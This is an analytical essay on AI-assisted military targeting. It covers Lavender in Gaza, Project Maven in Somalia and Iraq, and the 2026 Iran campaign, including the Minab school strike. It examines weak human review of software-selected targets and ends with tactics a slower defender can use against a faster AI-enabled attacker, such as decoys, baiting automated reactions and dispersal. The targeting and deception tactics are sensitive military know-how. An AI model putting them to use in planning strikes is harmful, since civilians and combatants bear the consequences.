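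An officer in a distant headquarters often sees only what the software has selected. In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026) describes workflows in which AI determines which options reach the commander. A reviewer may notice that the highlighted building is a clinic, but can hardly notice a better target that never appeared on the screen. Kahn and colleagues could not test for such omissions.

### The 20-second checks in Gaza

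The best-known claim about hurried review concerns Lavender, an AI-based Israeli system for identifying suspected militants in Gaza. The Israeli publications +972 and Local Call described the system in an April 2024 investigation, which Fortune (2024) covered. *Black Box Warfare*, in a passage quoted on Schneier on Security, states that Lavender identified more than 37,000 targets in the early weeks of the war, and repeats reports that many operators approved the system's suggestions in as little as 20 seconds.

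The Israeli army gives a different account. In a statement quoted in Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), it called Lavender "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources" and denied that it was a list of confirmed operatives the army could attack. According to The Washington Times (2024), the army also said its analysts must independently verify that each target is acceptable under international law and the army's own restrictions. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of checks lasting only seconds were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders had agreed to accept. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* judges that the army used AI more for speed than for accuracy, but cautions that outsiders cannot fully check the reports without access to the systems.

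Parts of both accounts could be true. An order to verify every target does not show how long anyone spent checking each one, and a database can work as a target list if the people who use it accept what it returns. If commanders chose the required level of confidence, they also largely chose the error rate, and an officer reading one file at a time could do little to change that rate.

A shortage of reviewers would be a weak justification for 20-second checks. Reviewing 37,000 names for 30 minutes each would take 18,500 hours, which 100 posts staffed around the clock could finish in about eight days. Some strikes could not have waited that long, but a suspected militant's name usually stays useful for more than a few minutes. The person's location might go out of date that quickly, but staff can check it separately.

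### Is a very quick check worse than none?

The Cipher Brief uses Lavender to argue against oversight that exists only in name. Reviewers can verify the software's result only by redoing its analysis, which cancels most of the time it saved. Under pressure they sign without checking, and the force accepts a delay without gaining any safety. The article compares this with Microsoft's use of American "digital escorts", who formally made changes to government cloud systems for more skilled engineers in China, often without understanding the changes.

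The article also accepts that a quick check can be valuable. Software sometimes makes mistakes that a person would not, and a reviewer can spot a target that looks nothing like what it should. The reviewer's corrections can also help improve the software.

How much a 20-second check has to catch depends on the target. With the earlier figures of 5% errors and 20 times the harm:

- If a target's value halves every 30 minutes, 20 seconds cost less than 1% of it. The check pays if it catches one error in about 137.
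- If the value halves every 30 seconds, 20 seconds cost 37% of it. The check pays only if it catches more than about 35% of errors.

The argument against token approval is therefore strong for incoming missiles and other targets that matter for a minute or less. For most other targets, the delay from a glance does almost no harm, and the problem is that the review was too short. For the slower target, a half-hour review that catches 60% of errors is worth about three times as much as a glance that catches 5%. A commander who sees an approval on the file may not know which kind of review took place.

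### Civilian deaths after Maven arrived

Some mistakes are hard to catch at a glance because the software has recognised the object correctly. In 2019 American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in the Syrian village of Barisha. *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars (Shabibi, 2026), reports that Maven detected a vehicle nearby that the military's human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack. A survivor named Barakat said that he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. Both friends died, and Barakat lost an arm. The U.S. military rejected his account of the harm and never released the results of a second review.

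Maven had found a real vehicle, which would count as a success in a test of its detection accuracy. A person then had to decide during the raid whether the people inside were a threat.

Shabibi also used Airwars records to compare American strikes in Somalia in the two years before and after Maven arrived there in December 2017. Airwars collects local reports of strikes and the people they harmed. Its totals can be far higher than the military's, partly because it uses evidence the military may not have. After one strike in 2020, for example, the American command reported one dead terrorist and no civilian casualties, but Airwars found a Somali journalist's post about relatives killed and injured in the strike (The Intercept, 2020). Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) gives the totals for both periods.

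| | Two years before | Two years after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 | 2.4 times |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 | 3.2 times |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 times |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 | About 1.5 times |

At the earlier rate of 0.39 civilian deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The additional strikes therefore account for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher number of deaths per strike accounts for the other 19. The rise in the share of harmful strikes could be chance, since one in seven of the 64 earlier strikes is only about nine.

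Any of several changes besides Maven could have increased both the number of strikes and the harm from each. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". His administration loosened the rules for strikes there, which had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military used more contractors. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes involved AI, so nobody outside it can separate the effects of these changes from Maven's.

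Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm. This is a fair reading of the totals, which do not show that it increased harm either. Bot Mutiny cites a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, which reports that the detection accuracy of early versions of Maven fell below 30% in unfamiliar terrain and sometimes below 10%, though not necessarily in Somalia.

A review can also follow all the rules and still fail. The Pentagon investigated a 2018 strike in Somalia that killed a woman and a child, and found that the people involved had followed standard procedures (Pulitzer Center, 2023). Maven helped identify the targets for a later set of strikes in Iraq, in which the Pentagon admitted one civilian casualty. Airwars identified him as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student.

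The formula counts only the harm from wrong targets, but strikes on valid targets can also harm civilians nearby. An increase in strikes can therefore do harm that the formula leaves out. Shereshevsky compares a human-led process that finds 100 lawful targets a year with an AI system that finds 50 a day, or about 180 times as many. The law permits a force to attack lawful targets but does not require it to, and in the past a shortage of targets limited the destruction. Reviewers who check only whether each target is valid will not restore that limit, even if they never miss an error. The argument is theoretical, and Shereshevsky leaves open whether armies in a bitter urban war would have held back without the software.

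### Waiting in Afghanistan

The NATO-led force in Afghanistan slowed down on purpose. In July 2009 its commander, General Stanley McChrystal, restricted air strikes on houses that might have civilians inside. American officers also encouraged "tactical patience", which meant watching a suspicious person or building for longer when waiting put no one in immediate danger.

The United Nations mission attributed 828 civilian deaths to Afghan government and international forces in 2008, 596 in 2009 and 440 in 2010. Air strikes caused 552 of these deaths in 2008, 359 in 2009 and 171 in 2010. A smaller war does not explain the decline, because the number of foreign troops grew over the same period.

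Larry Lewis, an analyst who studied civilian casualties for the U.S. military, concluded that such measures had not made the force less effective or increased its own losses. One likely reason is that killing civilians turned people against the force and helped the insurgents recruit, so many hasty strikes had been worth less than they seemed. Many soldiers disagreed and complained that the rules denied them air support when they needed it. The evidence cannot fully settle this, because no experiment compared units told to be patient with units that were not, and much else about the campaign changed in those years.

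The delay also usually did little harm, because the insurgents had no aircraft and a drone could often circle above a suspect for hours. Waiting would do more harm to the force trying to retake the port, because the launcher would keep firing at its ferries.

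## What did the 2026 Iran campaign show about speed?

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran, in a campaign the US called Operation Epic Fury. According to reports cited by The Decoder, it was the first war in which the US military used AI at scale to select targets. The opening strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, and many other officials and commanders. Nine months later Iran was still attacking ships and American forces in the region, and talks to end the war had stalled.

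### The Maven Smart System

The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 with Google as an early partner. Democracy Now! reports that Google left after more than 3,000 of its workers signed a letter opposing the work, and that the data company Palantir then took over. In a Guardian essay reposted by Palestina Komitee, the technology historian Kevin Baker writes that Palantir spent six years turning Maven into a system that follows a target from first detection to the order to strike.

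Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described its use in Iran at a Palantir conference in March, which Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* covers. Together with other accounts, this suggests the following sequence:

1. Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other sources into one picture of the battlefield.
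2. It identified possible targets and ranked them.
3. It found the friendly unit in the best position to strike each one.
4. It generated courses of action for that unit, including the direction of attack and the munitions to use.
5. A commander approved the strike.

Anthropic's language model Claude ran inside Maven. In The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, US Air Force Lieutenant Colonel Patricia Brennan calls Claude an additional reasoning layer. Anduril's Lattice software combined sensor data. The Decoder reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. American forces also struck about 1,000 targets that day, but the matching totals don't prove that the two lists were the same. US databases had listed some of the sites as military for years.

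This was formally a decision-support system with a human in the loop. People also made the larger choices, such as when to attack, what kinds of target to hit and how long reviewers would have. In an interview for *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Steven Feldstein, a former US deputy assistant secretary of state, called the time available for checking each target "exceedingly small" but did not give a figure.

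### More than 13,000 targets in 38 days

Brennan reports that American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds, and more than 13,000 within 38 days. The remaining 12,000 or so targets over 37 days average about 324 a day, or one every four and a half minutes. O'Connor reports that the total reached 13,000 after one month, which would put the later average at about 400 a day, still less than half the first day's rate.

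The software could apparently have supported a much higher rate. According to a summary on techyes, an official told the journalist Katrina Manson that Maven had raised the number of targets the United States could hit daily from under 100 to 1,000, and that language models had raised it to as many as 5,000. At 5,000 a day, 13,000 targets would take less than three days. The campaign averaged about 7% of that rate, so something other than target selection must have limited its pace. Aircraft, missiles and worthwhile targets may have been scarce, or commanders may have chosen to spread the strikes out.

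Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command and ran the campaign, said AI tools could turn processes that had taken hours, and sometimes days, into seconds (The Philadelphia Inquirer, March 2026). He did not name the processes. The tool that passed threat warnings to aircrews worked in seconds, but Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that planning a strike with Maven took minutes. The rise from 100 to 1,000 targets a day was tenfold, far less than the 3,600-fold gain from cutting one hour to one second. As in the Air Force's planning experiments, individual steps sped up far more than the whole job.

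Cooper also said that the United States met its military objectives in under 40 days by degrading Iran's ability to project power beyond its borders and threaten the region and American interests. This may be true, but Cooper was the officer responsible for the campaign, and "degrading" doesn't specify how much damage would meet the objective. A force can lose most of its missiles and still have enough to keep tankers out of a narrow strait.

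### What happened after the first phase

The United States and Iran signed a memorandum of understanding in June to end the war, but the fighting continued. Perry (2026), in *The Iran war ended terribly for the US*, treated the war as over and concluded that Iran's government was the only party left in a strong position.

By July, according to Axios sources cited by O'Connor, Cooper had told the Pentagon, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the White House that the list of designated targets "had been mostly exhausted". O'Connor compares this with the Korean War and the war in Afghanistan, where American leaders also remarked on running out of targets. Those wars involved no software like Maven, so an air force can run out of targets before the enemy gives up even without AI, though faster targeting can make this happen sooner.

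Iran's strongest means of pressure was the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow waterway through which tankers leave the Persian Gulf. Iranian forces restricted traffic there after the first attacks, and six months into the war the strait was still shut (Fortune, *Six months into the Iran war, Hormuz is still shut*, 2026). Iran was then proposing that commercial ships follow set routes through Iranian and Omani waters, and wanted to exclude military ships. In early November the United States struck again in the strait (Arab News, *US strikes in the Strait of Hormuz create more questions*, 2026).

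ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) reported that by 23 November talks had stalled and the two sides were still exchanging strikes, though less intensely than at the start. The United States said it was blockading Iran's ports, while Iran claimed control of the Strait of Hormuz and said it was attacking ships there. In Yemen, fighting between Saudi-backed forces and the Iran-backed Houthis had intensified. In early December, Iran claimed that more tankers had hit sea mines despite American protection (CBS News, *Iran claims more tankers hitting sea mines in Strait of Hormuz*).

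Iranian state media say the United States must either continue an increasingly costly war or accept Iran's seven conditions for ending it (Press TV's *Iran turns Strait of Hormuz into Washington's biggest dilemma*, 2026). Tehran has an obvious interest in this account, and there is some evidence against it: oil prices were slowly falling in late November even as the attacks on tankers continued (CBS News' *Iran War Updates*). But the war did cause political damage in the United States, where President Trump and Vice President Vance both acknowledged that it had probably contributed to the Republicans' losses in the midterm elections on 3 November.

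### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. In an assessment last updated in October, Airwars (2026) counts at least 157 people killed, the vast majority of them children, and at least 95 wounded. O'Connor gives 156 dead, including 120 children. Earlier counts were higher. In March, Amnesty International (2026) reported 168 deaths, and some news reports gave at least 175.

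The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites an Amnesty analysis of satellite images, which found that the school had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016. The strike hit the school building directly, along with 12 structures in the base. The missiles therefore probably landed where the planners intended, and the planners had misidentified the building.

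The fullest account of how this happened is a September Bloomberg investigation that drew on officials involved in an internal Pentagon review. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises it. US databases had listed the compound as a military site for years. By 2018, satellite images showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main intelligence database. A Los Angeles Times report, covered by The Decoder, also describes a missed note and systems that did not share information.

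Some of the people who approved the strikes may have known that the information was old. According to Σγούρδου (2026), CNN reported in July that military personnel had ignored warnings about outdated database entries. Dnevni avaz's *Žurba, zastarjeli sistemi i srezan tim za zaštitu civila* (2026) reports that senior commanders knowingly bypassed the warnings. It also blames haste and cuts to the team that protects civilians. The Pentagon and Central Command declined to comment because the investigation was still open.

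Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon had cut its civilian-harm staff by about 90%, to fewer than 20 people. Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from it reviewed the Minab site before the strike. At half an hour per target, reviewing the first day's 1,000 targets would have taken ten people about six eight-hour shifts each, or one person about two months of daily shifts. Other staff also reviewed targets, but looking for civilians was not their specific job.

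### How far was AI to blame?

Maven helped staff cut work on target lists from hours to minutes. Some people at Central Command reportedly expected the software to flag old or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, but it did not. This resembles automation bias, except that they were relying on the software to warn them rather than following wrong advice.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software had caused the strike. After the strike, the company added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers missed. The change suggests that such a check was feasible, though it doesn't prove that the earlier version malfunctioned.

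The headline on Erfan's summary, "Pentagon Blames AI", overstates the investigation's findings. Vedomosti (2026), reporting on the same investigation, lists excessive trust in AI alongside outdated intelligence and late updates to satellite images. Sources who spoke to Semafor blamed people rather than the software. Baker similarly argues that people failed to update a database and that other people then built a system fast enough to make the failure lethal.

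Air Force Times reports that, in Pentagon data published by Bloomberg in 2024, Maven identified objects with about 60% accuracy, compared with 84% for human analysts. These figures are old and have little bearing on Minab, where the building was already in the database under the wrong description. A program that recognised every vehicle and radar perfectly could still have treated the school as part of the base.

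A slower campaign might also have hit the school. The database had been wrong for about ten years, and the analyst's note had been missing for seven. According to Semafor, reviewers who had only the outdated information would have had little reason to doubt it unless they compared old and new satellite images, and it was unclear whether anyone had asked for that comparison. But the campaign's speed made it less likely that anyone would ask. If the reports about ignored warnings are right, there was also a clear reason to look again.

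The order for an extensive assault came in the last days of February, and Washington, not Iran, chose the date. A few targets, such as a leader at a known address, may have been available only briefly. But the school was not going to move, and planners could have taken it off the first day's list to check it again with almost no military disadvantage.

### What the Pentagon has not published

On 11 March, Turse (2026) reported in *Pentagon Report* that a preliminary American finding attributed the strike to a US "targeting error". President Trump had at first suggested that Iran was responsible, while Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said only that the investigation was continuing and that the United States never targets civilians. As of June, the United States had acknowledged only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on a Revolutionary Guard base, according to Airwars. In July, an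 Associated Press reconstruction in The Philadelphia Inquirer cited an official who said the military had evidence almost immediately that the school's site had been struck.

In July, CNN reported that the Pentagon had also delayed an intelligence review of the strike (The Jerusalem Post, *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*). That month, lawmakers demanded the investigation's findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Officials told Bloomberg in September that the report had been almost complete for months, but it was still secret in late November. The best accounts of what Maven did and who saw the warnings therefore rely on anonymous officials, some of whom may want to protect themselves or their offices.

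Amnesty International found that the United States violated international humanitarian law by failing to take all feasible precautions, and heise online (2026) reported in September that the United Nations regards the strike as a war crime.

It is also unclear how many similar mistakes there were. The New York Times documented damage to 22 schools and 17 healthcare institutions in Iran. According to Airwars, Cooper denied that an American munition was involved in any of the 38 cases other than Minab. His denial does not rule out that Israeli weapons caused some of the damage.

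### The September hearing

Witnesses at a congressional hearing in Washington on 16 September said human approval may not be enough to keep control over AI-enabled decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). Authenticating a target means establishing that it is what its file describes.

People approved the Minab strike, but their decision depended on the file they were given. More time with the file would have helped if the officers had overlooked a warning in it. If the warning was in another system, someone had to search that system or order a new satellite image. Larry Lewis, the analyst who studied civilian casualties in Afghanistan, told O'Connor that such casualties often result from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and that AI can speed up this kind of error if it merely copies existing military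 tasks. He sees a bigger risk in not checking the results afterwards, because a force that doesn't assess its strikes can't tell whether its tools are making things better or worse.

There is also no rule requiring a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave civilian harm, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus. The commentary says Maven supported almost all of some 13,500 American strikes. The Pentagon made Maven a formal long-term programme in March, in the first weeks of the war.

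### Did the pace of strikes bring success?

Feldstein thinks leaders have confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. In this view, software like Maven maximises the number of high-value targets a force can strike but leaves open whether more strikes would achieve American objectives. Like the body counts in Vietnam, a count of targets does not show how close the war is to ending.

Brennan's assessment is more favourable, finding that the speed had real operational benefits, including for aircrew safety, but that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendation to prevent operational or strategic harm. Central Command has meanwhile expanded its use of the technology. Brennan notes that it reportedly used a Maven-like tool to help Saudi forces develop targets against the Houthis, and that it announced a joint military AI task force with the United Arab Emirates.

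These criticisms concern different failures. Analysts who questioned Maven at the right moment might have saved the children in Minab, but the Strait of Hormuz would still have closed. A government with a sound strategy could still have hit the school by relying on the same database.

In *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, Summers (2026) connects the two through the advisers in British targeting doctrine. A legal adviser advises on whether a force could strike a target under international law, and a policy adviser on whether it should. Even a lawful strike can split a coalition or anger a country whose help the attacker will need to settle the war. Minab had diplomatic consequences too. In November, Iran's ambassador told the UN Security Council that AI in warfare raises the risks of escalation, miscalculation and civilian casualties.

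Other explanations for the outcome have little to do with AI. Harrison Mann, a former US defence intelligence analyst, argues in *How Trump Lost the Iran War in Every Way Possible* (2026) that Trump kept redefining victory and that no amount of bombing and assassination could have achieved the war's original aim of regime change. It fits his argument that the strikes killed Khamenei on the first day, yet his son now leads the country. If Mann is right, a slower campaign with the same aim would also have failed.

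A related explanation is that Washington wanted too much. Responsible Statecraft's *By pursuing a big 'win' in Iran, Trump is destined to lose* (2026) predicts that the war is most likely to end with a minimal ceasefire that opens the way to a broader deal. Whether the campaign succeeded depends heavily on which aim is used to judge it. Within 40 days, it may have achieved Cooper's narrower aim of reducing Iran's military reach, but by December it had not changed the government or made the Gulf safe for shipping.

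Iran's resilience and geography also matter. Iran still borders the strait after thirteen thousand strikes, and hits on only a few tankers may be enough to keep a shipping company away. O'Connor also lists Korea, Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq as wars, fought before commanders had language models, in which superior American firepower did not bring a decisive result.

Feldstein's argument could be right even if these explanations are too. Leaders who expect software to deliver a quick victory may define victory less carefully. Hegseth announced an "AI-first" strategy in January, a month before the war, and Cooper said in March that AI let leaders decide "faster than the enemy can react". But neither statement shows that anyone chose the war's aims because of the software, and earlier presidents who didn't have it also overestimated bombing.

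The campaign is strong evidence against the idea that a high enough strike rate brings strategic success by itself. It is much weaker evidence that speed did harm, because we can't know how the war would have gone at 100 targets a day. A slower campaign might have spared the school, but the US might also have lost more aircraft and Iran might have kept more missiles.

### Iran as the slower side

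The United States had the faster targeting system in this war, so the campaign is better evidence of what speed can achieve than of how to withstand a faster adversary. The only evidence about the slower side comes from Iran's conduct. American forces also had far more air power than Iran, which makes it hard to separate the effect of fast decisions from the effect of having more aircraft and missiles.

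Iran lost its leader and many commanders on the first day and kept fighting. It could not match the American rate of strikes, but it could threaten shipping in the strait without doing so. A mine can damage a tanker days after it is laid, however quickly the other side selects targets. American forces can strike Iranian boats and launchers, but Maven cannot shorten the time it takes to clear mines and escort tankers.

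In US Army doctrinal terms, Iran regained some of the initiative, because the United States had to respond to the closure with strikes, escorts and its own blockade. The recovery was only partial because the American blockade put Iran under pressure too. It is unclear whether Iran planned this from the start. Tehran describes the restrictions as a defensive response to the attack.

Few other countries could copy this approach. Iran controls one shore of a waterway that much of the world depends on, and it has so far been willing to bear heavy losses while the harm to its opponents builds up. The force ferrying troops under rocket fire has no such waterway to close and cannot wait nine months for its opponent to tire.

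## How can planners time actions against an opponent that reacts faster?

A force that decides slowly can still influence when it has to decide. It can make some decisions before the fighting starts, make others while the opponent's forces are reloading or at sea, and protect itself well enough that a late decision is still useful.

Suppose an attacker on the mainland wants to land troops on an island across a strait, and the island's forces have to keep them from securing a foothold until allied ships arrive in 72 hours. The attacker's software can give a missile a new target in two minutes. The defender's headquarters needs 60 minutes for each new decision, because people check the intelligence, compare options and consider what the action could lead to. The attacker can retarget its missiles 30 times in that hour. If the defender halved its decision time, it would still take 15 times as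 long as the attacker.

The defender has:

- 12 trucks in three groups of four, each truck carrying four anti-ship missiles, with enough missiles for three full loads
- 36 decoy trucks
- a minefield off each of the two possible landing beaches, harmless until the headquarters arms it
- a reserve brigade inland, five hours by road from either beach.

The attacker's fleet takes eight hours to cross. For the first four hours, nobody on the island can tell whether it is heading for the northern or the southern beach.

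### Deciding before the fleet sails

The defender can make some decisions in advance by planning branches and sequels. A branch is an alternative within an operation, such as defending the southern beach instead of the northern one. A sequel is an operation that follows it, such as containing troops who have got ashore. Each needs an expiry time and a trigger, the observation that puts it into effect.

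Staffs can list these choices in a decision support matrix. According to Marine Corps University's *5-29 Decision Spt Tools*, the matrix shows where and when a decision must be made for an action to be possible, and links that decision to the places the force is watching. Planners find the latest time to decide by working backwards. If the fleet sails at hour 10, it lands at hour 18. The reserve needs five hours to reach a beach and the headquarters needs one to decide, so the commander has to start deciding by hour 12, two hours before the fleet reveals its direction.

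Even if the headquarters decided instantly at hour 14, the reserve brigade would arrive at hour 19, an hour after the landing. The planners can instead send the brigade to a crossroads three hours from its hiding place and two hours from either beach. They approve this move in advance, to begin when the fleet departs. The brigade takes an hour to pack and reaches the crossroads at hour 14, just as the fleet turns. The commander can then spend an hour deciding, and the brigade still reaches the right beach at hour 17.

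Expiry times keep forces from acting on an approval after the facts behind it have changed. A neutral convoy will pass through the strait at hour 30, so the authority to arm the mines ends then. After that, arming them requires new approval from the commander.

A staff has time to prepare only the branches that matter most, because three yes-or-no uncertainties produce eight combinations and six produce 64. From the Green Notebook's *Making Good Decisions on Time* (2022) recommends testing a plan against several possible enemy actions laid over one another in space and time. This exposes weak points and suggests branches, but staffs often skip it because it is slow. Small Wars Journal's *Flattening the Decision Cycle in Tactical Units* adds that commanders and subordinates who talk through likely situations beforehand decide much faster in the field. Both claims are plausible, but they are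 based on professional experience, not measurements.

The attacker may also do something for which the planners have no branch. U.S. Army staffs have a shorter planning method for such cases. According to The Lightning Press' *Rapid Decision-Making and Synchronization Process (RDSP)*, they skip the formal comparison of courses of action and look for a timely solution that works, even if it is not the best one. This could save part of the hour, but they would be less likely to notice a better option.

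### Short bursts and long pauses

When a missile truck starts firing, the attacker needs about one minute to detect the launch and two to re-task a missile, which then takes five minutes to cross the strait. The truck needs two minutes to fire its four missiles and three to pack up, so it leaves after five minutes, three minutes before the attacker's missile arrives.

The truck then hides for four hours to reload, and the headquarters plans the next burst during that time. If software cut this planning from 60 minutes to two, the truck would not fire any sooner. Human planning delays the truck only if it takes longer than the reload.

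The defender can shorten the gaps by staggering its three groups so that one fires every 80 minutes. That still leaves enough time to plan each burst separately, which takes 60 minutes. With four groups the interval would be 60 minutes, just long enough, but with five it would be 48 and the headquarters would fall behind. One planning team can therefore direct at most 240 ÷ 60 = 4 groups, the reload time divided by the planning time.

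A burst achieves more if other actions make the enemy vulnerable at the same moment. The U.S. Army's *FM 3-0 Operations* (2022) calls this convergence, which means combining effects from several domains to disrupt the enemy long enough for friendly forces to exploit the disruption. For example, the defender might jam the fleet's radars for ten minutes while the missiles approach. According to the manual, air, space and cyber units plan on different schedules and will not always be available, so commanders should ask for their help well in advance and not let a mission depend on short-notice requests. This suits a slow headquarters because much of the work has to happen early.

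Pauses are dangerous, however. In its 2019 doctrine, the U.S. Army divides operations into phases when a force cannot do everything at once, but warns that the force is vulnerable during the transitions. Commanders try to move between phases without stopping by setting clear conditions for the change, rehearsing it and reorganising units in time. In the strait, a pause for one group is safer if another group is ready to fire.

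The defender cannot keep this up for three days. Its three full loads provide nine group bursts, and at one every 80 minutes it would fire the last less than 11 hours after the first. It would then reach its culminating point as a missile force, with more than two days left. Under Army doctrine, commanders can plan for culmination by predicting which part of the force will run out of strength and having another ready to take over. The defender can also save its missiles for the hours when ships are crossing and rely on mines and troops the rest of the time.

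### Contests that software cannot shorten

*Fighting by Minutes* (first published in 1994), by the retired American officer Robert Leonhard, treats time as the most important dimension of war. A review on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, lists the book's four characteristics of time in war: duration, frequency (how often significant events happen), sequence and opportunity.

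Leonhard's most useful idea for a slower force is that armed forces are nearly always unready. A fighter jet, for example, spends most of its life on the ground, under repair or without a pilot. Leonhard uses the term "time flanks" for the periods before a force is ready to fight and after it no longer can. An opponent can attack during these periods, just as it might attack an exposed side.

AI shortens some of these periods much more than others. The attacker's re-tasking software is ready again after two minutes, but its launchers take six hours to reload and its fleet needs most of a day to regroup after a failed crossing. Fast re-tasking doesn't help while the launchers are empty. The defender therefore does better to shoot at transports and supply ships than to exchange fire with the launchers, where the attacker benefits most from its fast software.

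Chersicla, a U.S. Army strategist who reviewed the book, gives a larger example, a 2016 RAND wargame in which Russian forces needed at most 60 hours to reach the outskirts of Tallinn or Riga. NATO's problem was getting enough troops there in time. An extra hour of deliberation would use less than 2% of those 60 hours, while a brigade coming from another continent could miss the battle.

Attacking an unready opponent also has drawbacks. Leonhard describes a choice between pre-emption, which means acting sooner with less mass, and concentration, which means waiting to build up more. The defender could fire a few missiles at the transports while they are still loading, but that would mean striking mainland harbours and perhaps widening the war. Waiting lets the defender use all three groups against ships at sea, but also gives the fleet time to get ready.

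Leonhard also argues that wars tend to be shorter when significant events happen more often. If so, a defender waiting for help would have reason to limit such events. The Iran campaign is a counterexample, since 13,000 strikes in 38 days did not end it.

A slow contest favours whichever side can last longer. The islanders need food, and a larger opponent may have more ships and missiles to lose, but delay helps this defender because allied ships are due at hour 72. The method also fails if the attacker finds a faster route than the eight-hour crossing, such as landing troops by helicopter in under an hour.

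### Slowing the opponent down

The attacker's eight-minute response starts only when it detects a launch. If smoke, jamming and a launch site behind a hill delay detection by 20 minutes, its missile arrives 28 minutes after the launch instead of eight. This gives the truck's crew 20 more minutes to get away without requiring the defender's headquarters to decide anything faster.

The U.S. Army lists many ways to avoid detection, including short transmissions at low power, directional antennas, landlines, dispersed units and transmitters that imitate a unit somewhere else. It is particularly concerned about command posts, which have only a few minutes to move out of range of enemy fire once the enemy detects them. A headquarters that takes an hour to decide needs to survive for that hour, and to do so it can split into small groups in different buildings, with one ready to take over.

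Dispersal makes a force harder to destroy but also harder to coordinate. Its units take longer to assemble for an attack, and radio silence delays its orders. The Army therefore advises units to concentrate at the lowest level and for the shortest time possible, then spread out again.

Ukraine's experience suggests that good software can reduce this drawback. *Centralised Command, Distributed Control, Disconnected Training* (Vanderostyne, 2026) describes how Ukrainian units use the Delta system from laptops and phones in many places, so the loss of one headquarters does not stop them. A Ukrainian deputy minister credits Delta with cutting the time between finding and striking a target from days to minutes. In the 2025 exercise REPMUS, Delta coordinated more than 100 uncrewed vehicles on land, at sea and in the air.

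The days-to-minutes figure comes from the government that developed Delta and covers only individual strikes, so it is weak support for Vanderostyne's broader conclusion that the side that combines data and carries out decisions fastest has the advantage.

NATO tested a similar arrangement in exercise STEADFAST DUEL 2025, which spread control across several headquarters working around the clock. However, Vanderostyne finds that NATO's simulations often leave out hostile jamming and competition for limited data links, and that participants would have made significantly different tactical decisions if they had faced these problems. The exercise therefore gives little idea of how well dispersed headquarters would work while an enemy tried to cut them off from one another.

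### Baiting a fast reaction

An opponent that always reacts immediately is predictable. In the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, Azerbaijan flew old An-2 planes by remote control towards Armenian air defences. The batteries gave away their positions by firing at the planes, and Azerbaijan then destroyed the batteries with drones, loitering munitions and artillery. According to the U.S. Army, Armenia's air defence network collapsed.

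Armenia's systems were old, and the Army's account does not explain how the crews decided to fire. The example shows that bait can work, but not that it works better against AI. A battery that fires automatically would still be easy to bait if its software could not distinguish an empty plane from a dangerous one. A crew that suspected a trap could hold fire, though it might be wrong.

In the strait, a quarter of the trucks on the roads are real and the rest are decoys. If the attacker's software cannot distinguish them, the attacker has to hit four trucks on average to destroy one real one. Each missile fired at a decoy leaves a launcher tube empty for up to six hours.

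The defender can also bait larger movements. If it expects the attacker's software to send the fleet to whichever beach looks weakest, it can visibly keep troops away from the southern beach and lay most of its mines there. The software can recognise the trap in two minutes, but the ships may already be hours into the crossing.

Decoys have to be cheap enough to lose and convincing enough to draw fire, which endangers anyone nearby. A decoy parked beside a village may save a missile truck but get villagers killed, so someone has to choose the sites before the attacker launches its missiles.

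### Surviving the first hour

A late decision is useless if the forces it needs no longer exist. The number a force needs at the start is

N = n + r·t

- **n** is the number needed to carry out the decision.
- **r** is the number lost per hour.
- **t** is the time until the force acts, in hours.

Suppose a counterattack needs eight of the defender's twelve trucks, and the attacker destroys six an hour when they stand in the open. If the commander takes an hour to decide, the defender must start with 8 + 6 × 1 = 14 trucks, two more than it has. If the decoys draw three quarters of the attacks, losses fall to 1.5 trucks an hour and ten trucks are enough, so the commander can take the full hour without a faster headquarters.

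Troops can gain time in a similar way. The U.S. Army advises defenders to stay away from their prepared positions until contact is imminent, so that the first bombardment hits empty trenches. Units that must stay in one place should dig in. A second headquarters, spare radios and hidden ammunition also help troops gain time.

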